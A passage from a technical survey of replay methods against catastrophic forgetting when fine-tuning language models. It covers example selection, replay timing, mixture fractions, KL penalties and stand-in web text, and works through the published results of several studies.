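The second adapter in SuRe concerns how new learning enters the model, whichever examples the buffer holds. The optimizer trains a "fast" adapter on the mixed batches. After every step, a "slow" adapter of the same shape moves a small way towards it:

slow ← β × slow + (1 − β) × fast

When training ends, the developer discards the fast adapter and uses the slow one. With β = 0.995, the slow adapter moves 0.5% of the way towards the fast one at each step. A change in the fast adapter that lasts 20 steps and then reverses therefore shifts the slow one by less than 10% of that change, while a change that lasts 600 steps shifts it by about 95%. The averaging dampens short-lived swings towards the newest task.

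Averaging added about 3 points on the fifteen tasks with either selection rule, as much as surprise selection did. With ordinary replay, average accuracy fell from 72.9% just after each task to 69.1% at the end. With surprise selection and the slow adapter, it rose from 70.3% to 75.1%, because the slow adapter lags behind and catches up while later tasks are training.

The best value of β depends on the length of training. With batches of 64 and one pass through the data, the fifteen tasks take only about 235 steps in total, so a β of 0.995, which averages over roughly the last 200 steps, covers most of the sequence. Raising β to 0.999 cut accuracy from 75.8% to 58.1%, probably because in 235 steps the slow adapter can move only about a fifth of the way to the weights it is averaging. If each task took thousands of steps, a 200-step average would cover only the end of the newest task, so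 β would probably have to be closer to 1.

The benefit was less consistent elsewhere. On Llama, the slow adapter raised the four-task score with surprise selection from 72.3% to 76.0% but lowered the fifteen-task score from 68.5% to 67.0%. Hazard and colleagues also trained a model on scientific and philosophical text from five domains, one after another. Random and surprise selection both gave a perplexity of 15.7. Adding the slow adapter to surprise selection lowered perplexity to 11.6, slightly better than the 12.0 from joint training.

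### Choosing by instruction or by gradient

*InsCL* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) chooses past examples by their instructions. The experiments trained LLaMA-7B on 16 categories of task, using full fine-tuning rather than LoRA. The budget was 200 past examples for each earlier category. *InsCL* gives more of this budget to old tasks whose instructions differ most from the current ones, on the reasoning that training on a task also refreshes similar ones. Within a task, it favours instructions with many rare intentions. GPT-4 tags each instruction with its intentions, and the instruction's score is the sum of log(N / f) over its tags, where N is the number of stored instructions and f is how many of them carry the tag. With 1,000 instructions, a tag that appears on 10 of them adds 4.6 to the score, and one that appears on 100 adds 2.3.

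Wang and colleagues measured each score as a percentage of what a model trained only on that task achieves. Averaged over training and three task orders, the score was 80.8% without replay, 92.0% with random replay and 93.7% with InsCL. Two other selection rules did much worse than random replay. One replayed the examples closest to the centre of each cluster of similar data and averaged 83.9%, because it treated examples with long instructions and short inputs as almost identical and filled the buffer with near-duplicates. The other replayed the instructions least like the current ones and averaged 86.2%. Task order made a bigger difference than switching from random replay to InsCL. Random replay averaged 95.2% when the easiest tasks came first and 88.0% when they came last.

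Gradients offer a more direct signal, since the change in loss on one set of examples depends on how closely its gradient aligns with the training gradient. Yan, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *From Acting to Learning*, trained rank-16 adapters on Qwen3-4B to do household tasks in a text-based simulator. They chose 256 records from each of two pools of successful actions and showed the model each one three times. The gradient rule keeps the records whose gradients are closest in direction to those of 40 target examples.

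| Selection rule | Task success, pool 1 | Task success, pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.2% | 67.2% |
| Random, with quotas for task and action type | 77.3% | 68.7% |
| Highest surprise | 77.3% | 69.1% |
| Highest surprise, with quotas | 78.9% | 68.4% |
| Gradient match | 81.4% | 73.2% |

Surprise selection scored 1.6 points higher than random choice with quotas in one pool and 0.2 lower in the other, much as in SuRe. Gradient matching beat random choice with quotas by more than 4 points in both pools, and it also beat plain random choice on a separate set of tasks. But the experiment covered only one round of training on new skills. Yan and colleagues did not test whether gradient matching also prevents forgetting, and they could not rule out that it partly selects examples by length. To use it for replay, a developer would also have to keep old-task examples to serve as the 40 targets.

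### When careful selection is worth the trouble

An equal random quota per task is the sensible starting point. It requires only knowing the task boundaries, and it accounts for most of SuRe's gain over a reservoir on T5. Surprise selection needs one extra pass through each task's data to compute the scores. On clean data, with many tasks and only a few dozen slots for each, an extra point of accuracy may justify that pass. With four tasks, SuRe's total advantage over a reservoir was 0.3 points, too little to justify it. The case for surprise selection is weaker still when labels are noisy, because it favors the examples most likely to be mislabeled. A developer who can keep all the old data doesn't need to choose and can draw a fresh random sample for every epoch.

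*SPRInG* (2026), a system that adapts a model to individual users' writing, also concludes that the exact rule for choosing which examples to keep matters little. It compared four rules for filling a fixed-size buffer, including keeping the highest-scoring examples and spreading the slots across clusters of similar texts. For the rules that used scores or clusters, word-overlap scores on writing abstracts ranged from 0.332 to 0.351 in one setting and from 0.345 to 0.350 in another.

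### Spacing replay over time

Most of the methods above mix past examples into training at a steady rate. The MSSR method of Lu and colleagues also decides when to replay them. It is inspired by an idea from psychology that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly, so they remember best when they review at widening intervals. Lu and colleagues do not assume that language models forget as people do.

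MSSR gives each past example a memory strength m, which starts at 1 and shrinks at every training step:

m ← m × exp(−(α + γ × difficulty) / S)

An example's difficulty, between 0 and 1, comes from its recent loss, and S is its stability. At the default settings (α = 0.01, γ = 0.2) and the lowest stability, S = 1, the easiest examples lose half their strength in about 61 steps and the hardest in about 3. Replaying an example resets its strength m to 1 and raises S a little, so its strength then falls more slowly. MSSR is more likely to draw examples with low strength from the buffer.

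MSSR replays past examples at increasing intervals, starting at 100 steps. If the schedule restarts at the beginning of a 2,000-step task, replay occurs at about steps 100, 248, 462, 768, 1,201 and 1,801. The share of past examples in the mixed batches is meant to fall from 30% towards 5%, but at the default rate it is still 29.5% after 2,000 steps and 25% after 22,000, the length of an eleven-task sequence. In practice, MSSR mostly varies which examples it replays and how often.

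Lu and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. The table gives average accuracy over a general-knowledge test and the two kinds of mathematics.

| Model | No replay | Replay at fixed intervals | MSSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48.5% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% | 53.0% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.1% | 52.8% | 54.5% |

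MSSR scored about 2 points higher than no replay and 1.5 higher than fixed replay. The gains were small because this sequence caused little forgetting that replay could repair. They were larger on eleven tasks, where Qwen's average score was 67.3% without replay, 70.6% with fixed replay and 75.0% with MSSR. The biggest improvement was on school science questions, from 43.2% with fixed replay to 56.9% with MSSR. On the easiest mathematics problems, MSSR did slightly worse than no replay.

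All of these results come from a single random seed, and the paper's evidence for widening the intervals is contradictory. In one table, forgetting is 4.5 points with widening intervals and zero with fixed intervals, yet the caption lists the widening schedule as having the lowest forgetting. In another, forgetting is 2.4 points with widening intervals and 4.8 with fixed intervals. The benefit of the spacing itself therefore needs support from other evidence.

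### Timing replay by how far the weights move

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FOREVER* that replay should be timed by how much the model has changed rather than by training steps, because a step can change the model a lot or a little. Their method adds up the length of every update to the adapter's weights. The total over the first 24 steps of a task defines one "model day", and the method replays past data when the running total reaches 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 model days. Each time, the model trains for two epochs on a buffer that holds 2% of each past task's data. A penalty also pulls the weights back towards their values at the end of the previous task, more strongly when recent updates have been large.

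On 15 varied language tasks, a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 model finished with an average score of 8.2 without replay, 34.6 with past examples mixed into every batch, 34.7 with replay at fixed intervals, 42.1 with FOREVER and 48.2 with joint training. Replay spacing explains only a small part of FOREVER's large lead over simple replay. Feng and colleagues compared schedules on one of their task orders, with the same replay budget and the penalty in place.

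| Replay events, in model days | Average score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 … | 42.5 | −2.8 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 … | 42.3 | −2.6 |
| 1, 4, 9, 16 … | 41.5 | −3.2 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 … | 40.9 | −3.6 |
| 15, 7, 4, 2, 1 (intervals that shrink) | 37.2 | −7.8 |

Replaying examples at widening intervals scored 1.6 points higher than replaying them at even ones. Removing the penalty lowered the score by 2.6 points. Measuring time in training steps instead of weight movement lowered it by 1.2 points, which is surprising because the two measures nearly agree. If every update were the same size, day 7 as measured by weight movement would fall at step 168, and in practice it fell between about steps 140 and 180.

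The best-supported finding is that early replay matters. While the model trained on a new task, its loss on old tasks rose more than seven times as fast in the first 60 steps as between steps 240 and 300. That fits the poor result for shrinking the intervals between replays, and Luo and colleagues' finding that models lose a behaviour long before they lose the representations behind it. The exact sequence of intervals made little difference. A training script that mixes past examples into every batch already replays them during those first steps, so its users would gain less from a replay scheduler than from a penalty on weight drift.

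## How much past data to mix in

A developer who mixes past examples into every batch must choose how many to include. Published settings range from well under 1% of the training examples to more than 30%. The range is wide partly because some experiments test how to preserve what a model learned in pretraining, while others test how to preserve a few recently learned tasks. The percentages also often measure different quantities, as with the three meanings of "1% replay" in the running example.

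### Where the 1% figure comes from

Scialom and colleagues (2022) taught an instruction-following model a series of new tasks and found that replaying 1% of the earlier data was enough to preserve the earlier skills. Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) used 5% when they continued pretraining models on new text.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, studied the question more systematically at Apple. They pretrained five models, with between 41 million and 1.27 billion weights, on general web text. They then fine-tuned each model on each of twelve kinds of text, including arXiv papers, court opinions and mathematics problems, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. Pretraining text made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the fine-tuning mixture. Testing every combination took 1,500 runs. The researchers measured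 forgetting as the rise in loss on held-out pretraining text, at the point where the model did best on held-out text from the new domain.

Without replay, the loss on pretraining text kept rising during fine-tuning, and it rose most in small models. With 1% replay, the rise nearly stopped, and the best loss on the new domain hardly changed. In one run, that 1% was only about 600,000 tokens of old text.

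### The forgetting formula, worked through

Bethune and colleagues fitted one formula to the results for each domain:

pretraining loss after = pretraining loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

D is the number of fine-tuning tokens available, N is the number of weights in the model, and p is the mixture fraction. The constants A, B, E, α and β differ by domain. Forgetting increases with D and decreases with N. Replay multiplies N by 1 + Bp, so it has the same effect on forgetting as enlarging the model by that factor.

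For arXiv papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74. At p = 1%, the multiplier is 1 + 5.44 = 6.44, and 6.44^0.74 is about 4. Replaying 1% therefore cuts the middle term to about a quarter of its value, the same reduction as making the model 6.4 times larger. The results for other proportions are as follows.

| Mixture fraction | Multiplier 1 + Bp | Forgetting term left (arXiv) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.54 | 73% |
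| 0.5% | 3.72 | 38% |
| 1% | 6.44 | 25% |
| 5% | 28.2 | 8% |

The benefit of replay depends on the model. For the smallest model, fine-tuned on 3 million tokens of arXiv papers, A = 1,523 and β = 0.30, and the middle term is 0.31 without replay and 0.08 with 1% replay. The constant E adds 0.06 in both cases, so replay reduces the total rise in loss from 0.37 to 0.14. For the largest model, the middle term is only 0.02 without replay, so 1% replay reduces the total rise only from 0.08 to 0.07.

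Replay cannot remove the forgetting represented by E, which Bethune and colleagues attribute to the learning rate. Pretraining ends with very small steps that refine the model, and fine-tuning at a larger, constant rate undoes some of that refinement even if every example is old.

The formula's average error is 0.5%. With constants fitted only on models up to 334 million weights and datasets up to 3 million tokens, it also predicted the pretraining loss of the larger runs to within 0.83%. These are percentages of the whole loss, so the errors can still be large compared with the forgetting term. If the loss is 3, an error of 0.5% is 0.015, more than half of the largest model's forgetting term in the example above. The formula is therefore more useful where forgetting is large.

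The one-quarter figure also applies only to arXiv. Based on the fitted constants, 1% replay would leave less than 4% of the term for mathematics problems (B = 9,135) and about half for Wikipedia (B = 287, α = 0.53).

Bethune and colleagues trained all the model's weights, leaving adapters to future work, and replayed pretraining text, so their results aren't evidence about LoRA or about replaying earlier fine-tuning tasks. Their models had already seen between 5 and 100 billion tokens of pretraining text, and a task recently learned from 5,000 examples is probably easier to forget. They also drew fresh pretraining text throughout, whereas a buffer repeats the same examples. When they capped the supply at between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens, keeping p at 1%, very little old text was enough for the smallest model as long as the fine-tuning set was also small. With a large fine-tuning set,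 training ran longer, so the model saw the same old text many times, overfitted it, and forgot more.

### How often, and how many: sweeps over task sequences

Hazard and colleagues' LoRA runs, on fifteen tasks of 1,000 examples each, are closer to the running example. They varied the replay ratio with the buffer fixed at 300 examples, then varied the buffer size with the ratio fixed at 1:4. The tables below give final average accuracy for random choice within equal quotas and for their best method, surprise selection with the slow adapter.

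| Replay ratio (buffer of 300) | Mixture fraction | Random, equal quotas | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | 33% | 73.4 | 76.1 |
| 1:4 | 20% | 72.3 | 74.6 or 75.0 |
| 1:8 | 11% | 69.1 | 72.7 |
| 1:16 | 6% | 66.6 | 69.4 |

| Buffer size (ratio of 1:4) | Share of all 15,000 examples | Random, equal quotas | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1% | 71.5 | 72.1 |
| 300 | 2% | 72.3 | 74.6 or 75.0 |
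| 500 | 3% | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| 1,500 | 10% | 73.0 | 76.0 |

The double entry comes from an inconsistency in the paper. Both sweeps include a 300-example buffer at a 1:4 ratio, and five of the six methods score the same in both. But the best method scores 74.56 in the buffer sweep and 75.01 in the ratio sweep. Since 75.01 is also its score with a 500-example buffer, it is probably a copying error in the ratio sweep, and 74.6 is the safer figure. The discrepancy doesn't affect any important conclusion.

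When past examples were chosen at random, cutting the ratio from 1:2 to 1:16 lowered the score by 6.7 points, while making the buffer ten times larger raised it by only 1.5. Within these ranges, how often the model saw past examples mattered more than how many different ones it saw. Most of the loss came from ratios below 1:4. Raising the ratio from 1:4 to 1:2 gained about a point, which is close to the noise in these experiments.

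Even at 1:16, the lowest replay ratio tested, the model finished at 66.6%, against 4.2% without replay. At that ratio, each task's training includes about 62 past examples, so by the last task each of the fourteen earlier tasks gets only four or five. But if the sweep used the published algorithm, which replays only half as much as the stated ratio, the actual ratios ran from 1:4 to 1:32, and the sensible range is lower than the labels suggest.

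Chen and colleagues provide a second series of results, from the plain-replay baseline in their full fine-tuning runs on TRACE. The baseline replays a percentage of each earlier task's data, so even a small percentage becomes a substantial share of training by the eighth task.

| Budget per earlier task | Past examples at the eighth task | Mixture fraction at the eighth task | Final accuracy | Backward transfer |
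|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 55.0 | −13.9 |
| 1% | 350 | 7% | 62.6 | −4.3 |
| 2% | 700 | 12% | 63.7 | −3.9 |
| 5% | 1,750 | 26% | 64.5 | −3.5 |
| 10% | 3,500 | 41% | 66.1 | −1.4 |

The first 1% brought about two thirds of the improvement in accuracy. However, the averages do not match the per-task scores in the same paper. Calculated from those scores, final accuracy is 65.5% at the 1% budget, not 62.6%, and 57.7% without replay, not 55.0%. Backward transfer is −3.7 at the 1% budget and −11.3 without replay. The two accuracy averages are off by similar amounts, so the gain from the first 1% is still about 8 points. But the discrepancy is nearly as large as the gain from raising the budget tenfold, so the later rows are less reliable than the first two.

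Zhang, Ruia and colleagues (2025), in *When Less is More*, tested the widest range of buffer sizes under LoRA, from 0% to 20% of the old data. They trained rank-8 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, first on eight sets of language-understanding questions, then on school mathematics, then on code. They ran each experiment three times, storing each of the frozen model's weights in 16, 8 or 4 bits, because lower precision saves memory. After the mathematics stage, accuracy on the language questions was 45% without replay and 65% with a 0.1% buffer.

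A 0.1% buffer is larger than it sounds. The standard collection of those eight datasets has about 170,000 examples, and the mathematics set has about 7,500. If the researchers used the full collection, a 0.1% buffer would hold about 170 past examples, or 2% of the mathematics stage, and a 20% buffer would hold 34,000, more than four for every new example. With 20% replay, the 16-bit model was training on the old task as much as on the new ones, and it finished at 77.9% on the language questions, up from 74.4% just after learning them.

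Zhang, Ruia and colleagues recommend buffers of 1% to 2% for language understanding and 5% to 10% or more for mathematics and code. They ran each setting only once, and they contradict themselves about low-precision models, writing in the abstract that these need less replay and in the conclusion that they are especially sensitive to buffer size. Their finding that small amounts of replay help considerably is more reliable, since it held at all three precisions.

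Lu and colleagues also varied the buffer size in their MSSR experiments. The model kept more of its earlier skills with every increase, but the gains shrank beyond 2,048 examples.

### The proportions that researchers choose

Many papers use one proportion of past data without testing others. The replay baseline in *UniMem* trains on blocks of ten tasks, with past examples fixed at 10% of the data. With 200 examples per task, a full block has 2,000 examples, 200 of them from past tasks. By the tenth block, those 200 have to cover ninety earlier tasks, at about two examples each.

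*GeRe* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replayed 1,000 fixed passages of general web text while training Llama-3.1-8B on fifteen tasks. It compared adding all 1,000 passages to each task with putting 4 in every batch of 64. With rank-8 adapters, adding all 1,000 left the model with 58.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 75.5% on the fifteen tasks. Using 4 in 64 gave 56.5% and 73.4%, hardly better than the 55.8% and 73.4% without replay. One likely reason is that adding all 1,000 makes about 21% of the training examples general text over the whole sequence, compared with 6% for 4 in 64. Under full fine-tuning, though, 4 in 64 did better on both tests, so quantity cannot be the only factor.

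The table converts the settings of these and some earlier studies into mixture fractions.

| Study | What it replays | Setting as described | Past share of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues | Pretraining text | 0.1% to 5% of the mixture | 0.1% to 5% |
| Hsiao and colleagues | Earlier stages | 0.5% of the new data, per earlier dataset | About 1.5% at the third stage |
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | General web text | 4 in every batch of 64 | 6% |
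| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | General web text | 1,000 passages with every task | 7% to 80%, depending on task size |
| Hazard and colleagues | Earlier tasks | 1:16 to 1:2 | 6% to 33% |
| Chen and colleagues | Earlier tasks | 1% to 10% of each earlier task | 7% to 41% at the eighth task |
| *UniMem* | Earlier tasks | 10% of each block | 10% |
| Yao and colleagues | Earlier domains | Every fourth training step | 25% |
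| Zhang, Ruia and colleagues | Earlier datasets | 0.1% to 20% of the old data | About 2% to 82% in the mathematics stage |

Once converted, most of the settings for sequences of tasks come out between 6% and 40%, even where the headline figure is 1%.

### What moves the right amount

The clearest factor is how much the new material differs from the old. In Bethune and colleagues' formula, fine-tuning the smallest model on 3 million tokens of mathematics problems, which look little like web text, adds 0.64 to the pretraining loss before the constant E, while Wikipedia adds only 0.10. But replay also helps much more with mathematics. With 1% replay, the mathematics figure falls to 0.02 and the Wikipedia figure to 0.05. Replay is therefore more necessary for unfamiliar tasks, but they may not need a large share of it.

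If the share of replayed data stays fixed, each earlier task gets less replay whenever a new one is added. In Hazard and colleagues' experiments, ordinary replay finished 3 points below joint training after four tasks and 7 points below after fifteen, although the fifteen tasks were also smaller and had fewer buffer slots each. Developers can instead keep the amount of replay per task constant, as Chen and colleagues did, but each training stage is then longer than the one before.

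The evidence on model size is mixed. Bethune and colleagues found that larger models forget less, and they suspect that small models have to divide a limited capacity between old and new data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a model with enough capacity can learn new data without changing its predictions on old data, provided that the training loss includes some of the old data. Yet *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that forgetting under ordinary LoRA training seemed to get worse as model size increased. These findings use different measures. Bethune and colleagues tracked the loss on web text, while the LoRA result concerns general performance, which starts higher in larger models and so has further to fall. With LoRA, a larger model may therefore not need less replay.

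The learning rate is worth checking before raising the replay share. Bethune and colleagues found that too high a rate pushed the model away from its pretraining performance, and settled on one-thirtieth of the peak pretraining rate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues raised theirs by up to three times for full fine-tuning and ten times for LoRA. At the high end, models trained with no replay or with plain replay dropped to nearly 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options. Plain replay at that scale could not make up for steps that were much too large. A lower rate is easier to try than a larger buffer, although too low a rate leaves the new task only partly learned.

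### When replay helps the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that past examples can speed up learning of the new task in some conditions. They trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens in total. Only 4 million distinct tokens came from a target domain (mathematics, code or instruction following), and the rest was general web text. The usual schedule puts all the general text before the target text. They instead moved some of the general text into the final stage and mixed it with the target text, keeping the total number of training steps the same.

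They measured the benefit as data efficiency, meaning how many times as much target data the usual schedule would need to reach the same loss on held-out target text. With the best replay share for each domain, the ratio was 1.87 for instruction following, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. (A figure caption in the paper attributes the 1.87 to mathematics instead.) For instruction following, a model trained with replay on 4 million target tokens did as well as one trained without it on about 7.5 million.

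Overfitting probably explains part of this. A small target set repeats many times, so the model starts to memorize it. Bethune and colleagues saw a milder version of the effect when they fine-tuned on 900,000 tokens of corporate emails. Adding pretraining text slightly lowered the loss on unseen emails because the model overfitted less quickly, but adding too much raised the loss again because the model saw too few emails. The benefit was larger for small models.

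Kotha and Liang also found that when three quarters of the target data had already appeared during pretraining, replay in the final stage no longer helped and sometimes hurt. Code, which they deliberately excluded from their general text, could tolerate less replay than the other two domains. A new task that looks nothing like the old data therefore causes more forgetting for replay to repair, but it also needs a larger share of the training.

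The result also held for models with 8 billion weights, for which Kotha and Liang had to approximate the earlier training data. Mixing in instruction-following conversations raised accuracy on web-navigation tasks by up to 4.5%, and mixing in general text raised accuracy on Basque questions by 2%. Both skills were probably rare in the original training data.

These experiments replayed fresh samples of general text, not examples from earlier fine-tuning tasks, so there is less reason to expect a gain from, for example, replaying support tickets while teaching a model to summarize meetings. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, replaying old text at a 25% share reduced new learning by about 2 points, and 50% replay lowered the Brazilian healthcare models' scores on one medical test by about 6 points.

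### Too much replay

Under a fixed training budget, every past example takes the place of a new one. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in continued pretraining, where a general model is trained further on a large body of specialized text. They trained models with 4 to 12 billion weights on legal or German text, with fixed replay shares including 10%, 17% and 32%. Each increase in the share reduced forgetting but weakened learning of the new domain. They also trained on all the available new and old data, using about twice as many tokens. This led to slightly less forgetting than their own method, described below, but weaker learning of the new domain.

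Replaying a fixed share of old data wastes some of the replay on material that the model would not have forgotten. Thede and colleagues sorted the old data into categories of knowledge and plotted how much the model forgot in each category with replay against how much it forgot without replay. A slope of 1 means that replay leaves the differences between categories unchanged, and a slope of 0 means that it removes them. For German, the slope was 0.93 at a fixed share of 17% and 0.78 at 32%, so nearly doubling the share mostly lowered forgetting by a similar amount in every category.

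Their alternative fills each place in a batch by comparing the scores of past and new examples. A past example's score is its current loss minus its loss under the original model, which measures how much the model has forgotten. A new example's score is its current loss minus its loss under a reference model already trained on the new domain, which measures how much is left to learn. Suppose a past passage had a loss of 2.0 before training and has 2.3 now, while a new passage has a loss of 2.5 and the reference model reaches 2.1. The scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so the new passage goes into the batch. At the start, every past example scores zero, so the batches are almost all new examples. The share of past examples rises as the model forgets.

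In the German run, the method settled at an overall replay share of 24%, and the slope fell to 0.39. On legal text, the 12-billion-weight model learned the new domain as well as it did with a fixed 10% share, but its general loss rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125, and it lost 4.9 points on general tests instead of 6.7. The advantage on general tests was smaller for Qwen models, whose original training data the researchers could not obtain. The method also needs a complete extra training run to produce the reference model, which may be more practical for a developer with 5,000 examples than for one with a legal library.

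Noticeable forgetting with a 10% share seems to contradict Bethune and colleagues' 1% result. The most likely explanation is the amount of new training. Bethune and colleagues trained on at most 30 million tokens and stopped each run at its best point, and their formula predicts more forgetting as the amount of new data grows.

### What this means for the running example

For the developer on the fifth task, a 1% mixture fraction means about 51 past examples per epoch, or 13 for each earlier task. With batches of 64, roughly half would contain no past examples. Bethune and colleagues' result does not justify a fraction this small, because it concerns pretraining knowledge under full fine-tuning.

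A ratio of 1:4 is a better starting point. It puts about 13 past examples in each batch and about 310 from each earlier task in each epoch. If the past examples are added on top of the new ones, this means a quarter more training. Based on Hazard and colleagues' sweep, 1:2 might raise accuracy on the whole sequence by a point, and 1:8 might lower it by three.

The buffer of 400 is adequate but a little small. Over five epochs at 1:4, the model would see each stored example about 16 times, often enough to risk memorizing it. A buffer of 2,000, or 10% of the old data, would cut that to about three times. Lu and colleagues found smaller gains beyond about that size. The larger buffer would probably add only a point or so of accuracy, but if the developer is allowed to keep the data, storing a few thousand more examples costs almost nothing.

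Replaying past tasks does little to protect general abilities that those tasks don't use, so the mix also needs a separate portion of general text. One percent of the mix would be about 60 passages. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' LoRA results suggest that this is too few, since mixing in 1,000 passages with each task recovered only about 3 of the 11 points the model had lost on MMLU.

Before settling on these numbers, the developer can train the fifth task at 1:8, 1:4 and 1:2 and compare accuracy on held-out examples from the old tasks and the new one. If moving to 1:2 lowers the score on the new task without raising the scores on the old ones, the extra replay isn't helping. If accuracy on the old tasks keeps falling even at 1:2, the learning rate is the next thing to check. The ratio may also need to rise as more tasks are added. At 1:4, a fifteenth task of the same size would leave each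 earlier task with only about 90 examples per epoch.

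## Replay when the original data is unavailable

A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model usually cannot replay its pretraining text, because the company that released the weights did not release the data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by Riemer and colleagues at IBM, explains that companies usually withhold this data because some of it is proprietary, some was produced by paid annotators, and publishing the rest could break licences or expose private information. Data from earlier fine-tuning tasks can also become unavailable, for instance when a customer contract requires its deletion.

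Stand-in replay uses public text that resembles the missing data, while self-generated replay uses text that the model wrote before the new training began. With either kind of text, the developer can train the model to predict the next word or penalize changes in its predictions. This choice of loss matters at least as much as the choice of text.

### Public web text under LoRA

Riemer and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, using rank-32 adapters with less than 0.5% as many weights as the model. Each model learned five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text, replying in an emotional conversation and writing a headline, one at a time from 1,000 examples. For every training example, they added zero, one, three or seven passages of up to 512 tokens from an open collection of web pages, and trained the model to predict the next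 word of each passage. The results average seven runs per setting.

General ability was the average score on six benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, coding and instruction following. Without replay, it fell by 15.4 points on average, even though each task had only 1,000 examples. The 14-billion-weight model dropped from 68.3 to 47.4, slightly below the 1.5-billion-weight model's score before fine-tuning, 48.1. Larger models also lost a larger share of their original score, from 19% for the smallest to 31% for the largest, so their higher starting point does not fully explain why they forgot more.

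Replaying one web passage per training example cut the average loss to 5.4 points. Three passages cut it to 4.6 and seven to 4.9, so more text of this kind would probably not have removed the remaining loss. One passage per example is a large share of training (a 1:1 replay ratio, or a 50% mixture fraction), but the absolute amount of text is small, since 1,000 passages hold at most 512,000 tokens.

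Replay barely affected how well the models learned the new tasks. Riemer and colleagues measured this with BERTScore, which rates how closely an answer matches a reference answer in meaning. The score rose by 2.5 points without replay and by 2.4 with one replayed passage per example. However, the models already scored about 81 before training, so they had little left to learn, and the extra text might have interfered more with a harder task. The experiment shows that web text protects general ability, but it did not test a sequence of tasks, so it does not show whether web text also protects earlier fine-tuning tasks.

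### How a KL penalty works

The second part of the IBM recipe is a KL penalty, measured against the original model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each word position, Riemer and colleagues computed

KL(new, original) = sum over words w of p_new(w) × log(p_new(w) / p_original(w))

and multiplied it by a weight β before adding it to the training loss. Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. If fine-tuning moves these to 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty (using natural logarithms) is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) = 0.04. If it moves them to 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.51. The shift in probability is four times larger, and the penalty is more than ten times larger.

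The penalty therefore restricts large changes more than small ones. For a small change Δ in the weights, it is approximately ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly a change in each direction affects the predictions. A change that barely affects the predictions adds almost no penalty, however large it is. At the start of training, Δ is zero and the penalty has no gradient, so it has no effect until the model begins to drift.

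LoRA makes this penalty easy to add, since switching off the adapter gives the original model's predictions without a second copy of the weights. The table shows averages over the four models, in points.

| Web passages per new example | KL weight β | Loss of general ability | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
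| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

The method in the third row used no old text and applied the penalty only to the new task's examples. It still protected general ability better than adding one web passage per example did, but it reduced the gain on the new task by more than a quarter. Combining the weaker penalty with web text kept the full gain and cut the average loss to 2.8 points, though the 14-billion-weight model still lost 5.3.

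A penalty on new-task examples directly opposes learning the new task, which becomes a problem when the task requires a big change. In the TRACE experiments by Chen and colleagues, a model trained with a KL penalty scored 26.6% on meeting summaries right after training on that task, compared with 69.0% with plain replay. The training loss stopped falling early on three tasks (meeting summaries, code completion and simplifying German news), all of which differ greatly from what an instruction-tuned model normally does. The penalty did not cause this problem on multiple-choice tasks.

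When training on a sequence of tasks, the developer also has to choose which earlier model to compare the current one with. Riemer and colleagues compared with the model before any fine-tuning. In the running example, that choice would also push training on the fifth task to undo what the model learned from the first four. The developer can avoid this by saving a copy of the adapter after the fourth task and comparing with that version.

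### A fixed set of general passages

In their GeRe experiments, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tested what the model should learn from the 1,000 general passages they replayed with every task. They picked the passages at random from SlimPajama, a public collection built to imitate the training data of the first LLaMA model. They compared several losses, each added to ordinary next-word training.

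One option was a KL penalty. They proposed another, which constrains the values in the model's last layer instead of its predictions. Before training, they ran the original model on the passages and recorded the mean and standard deviation of each value. They set thresholds one standard deviation above and below the mean, and the loss penalizes a change only if it moves a value across one of them. With thresholds at −1 and 1, a value that started at 1.6 can fall to 1.2 without a penalty, but falling to 0.7 adds a penalty of 0.3.

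| Training on the 1,000 passages (LoRA) | MMLU at the end | Average on the 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 73.4 |
| Next-word prediction | 58.7 | 75.5 |
| Next-word prediction and KL penalty | 61.0 | 74.8 |
| Next-word prediction and threshold loss | 65.3 | 75.1 |
| Reference: original model (MMLU), joint training (tasks) | 66.5 | 80.3 |

The threshold loss preserved nearly all of the model's general knowledge with a set of texts small enough to reuse indefinitely. It helped even more under full fine-tuning, where it reached 60.8 on MMLU and 74.5 on the tasks, compared with 50.5 and 39.3 for next-word prediction. The thresholds themselves contributed little to this gain, since penalizing the squared change in the same numbers, with a large weight, reached 60.7 and 72.6.

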